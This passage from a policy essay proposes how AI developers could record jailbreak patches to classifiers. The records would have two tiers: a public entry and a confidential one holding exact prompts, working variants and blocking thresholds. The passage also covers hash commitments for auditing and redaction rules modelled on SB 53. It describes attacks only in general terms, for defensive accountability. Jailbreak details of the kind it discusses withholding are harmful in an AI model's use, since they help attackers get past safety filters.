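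Small changes can have short entries. For a routine retraining, the software that deploys the classifier could fill in most fields automatically, and it could block the release of any change without an entry. Manual records tend to fall behind, as xAI's apparently did.

### Keeping attack details confidential

Publishing a full record of a jailbreak would help attackers, so developers need two linked entries. The public entry would contain all ten fields but describe the attack only in general terms, such as "requests for code repair that reveal vulnerabilities". The confidential entry would add the exact prompts, the variants that still work, the classifier's blocking threshold and samples of its training data.

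Announcing a patch to a hosted model reveals less to attackers than releasing a patch for ordinary software. Attackers can compare a program's old and new code to locate the flaw, but they can't do this with a classifier on Anthropic's servers. An entry in a public patch record might still prompt them to look for weaknesses in the area it names, which is a good reason to delay the entry until the fix is in place, but not to omit it.

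Outside testers should be able to read the confidential entry. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks and to share the resulting safeguards for independent testing. Government access alone is not ideal when the government is a party to the dispute, as it was over Fable 5, so an independent laboratory or clearing house should see the entry too.

A developer can also prove later that it has not rewritten the confidential entry. It publishes a fingerprint:

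c = H(s ‖ e)

Here e is the confidential entry, s is a long random string, ‖ joins the two, and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The developer publishes the code c on the day of the patch and keeps e and s private. An auditor who later receives both can repeat the calculation, and changing even one character of the entry would give a different code. The random string stops outsiders from guessing the contents of a short entry and checking the guess. The method does not prove that the entry was accurate when the developer wrote it, so the auditor still has to rerun some of the tests.

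SB 53 has a comparable rule for the documents it requires developers to publish. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Patch records could use the same rule with a date for reconsidering each redaction, because once a jailbreak no longer works on any major model, its prompts are more useful to people testing the next filter than to attackers.
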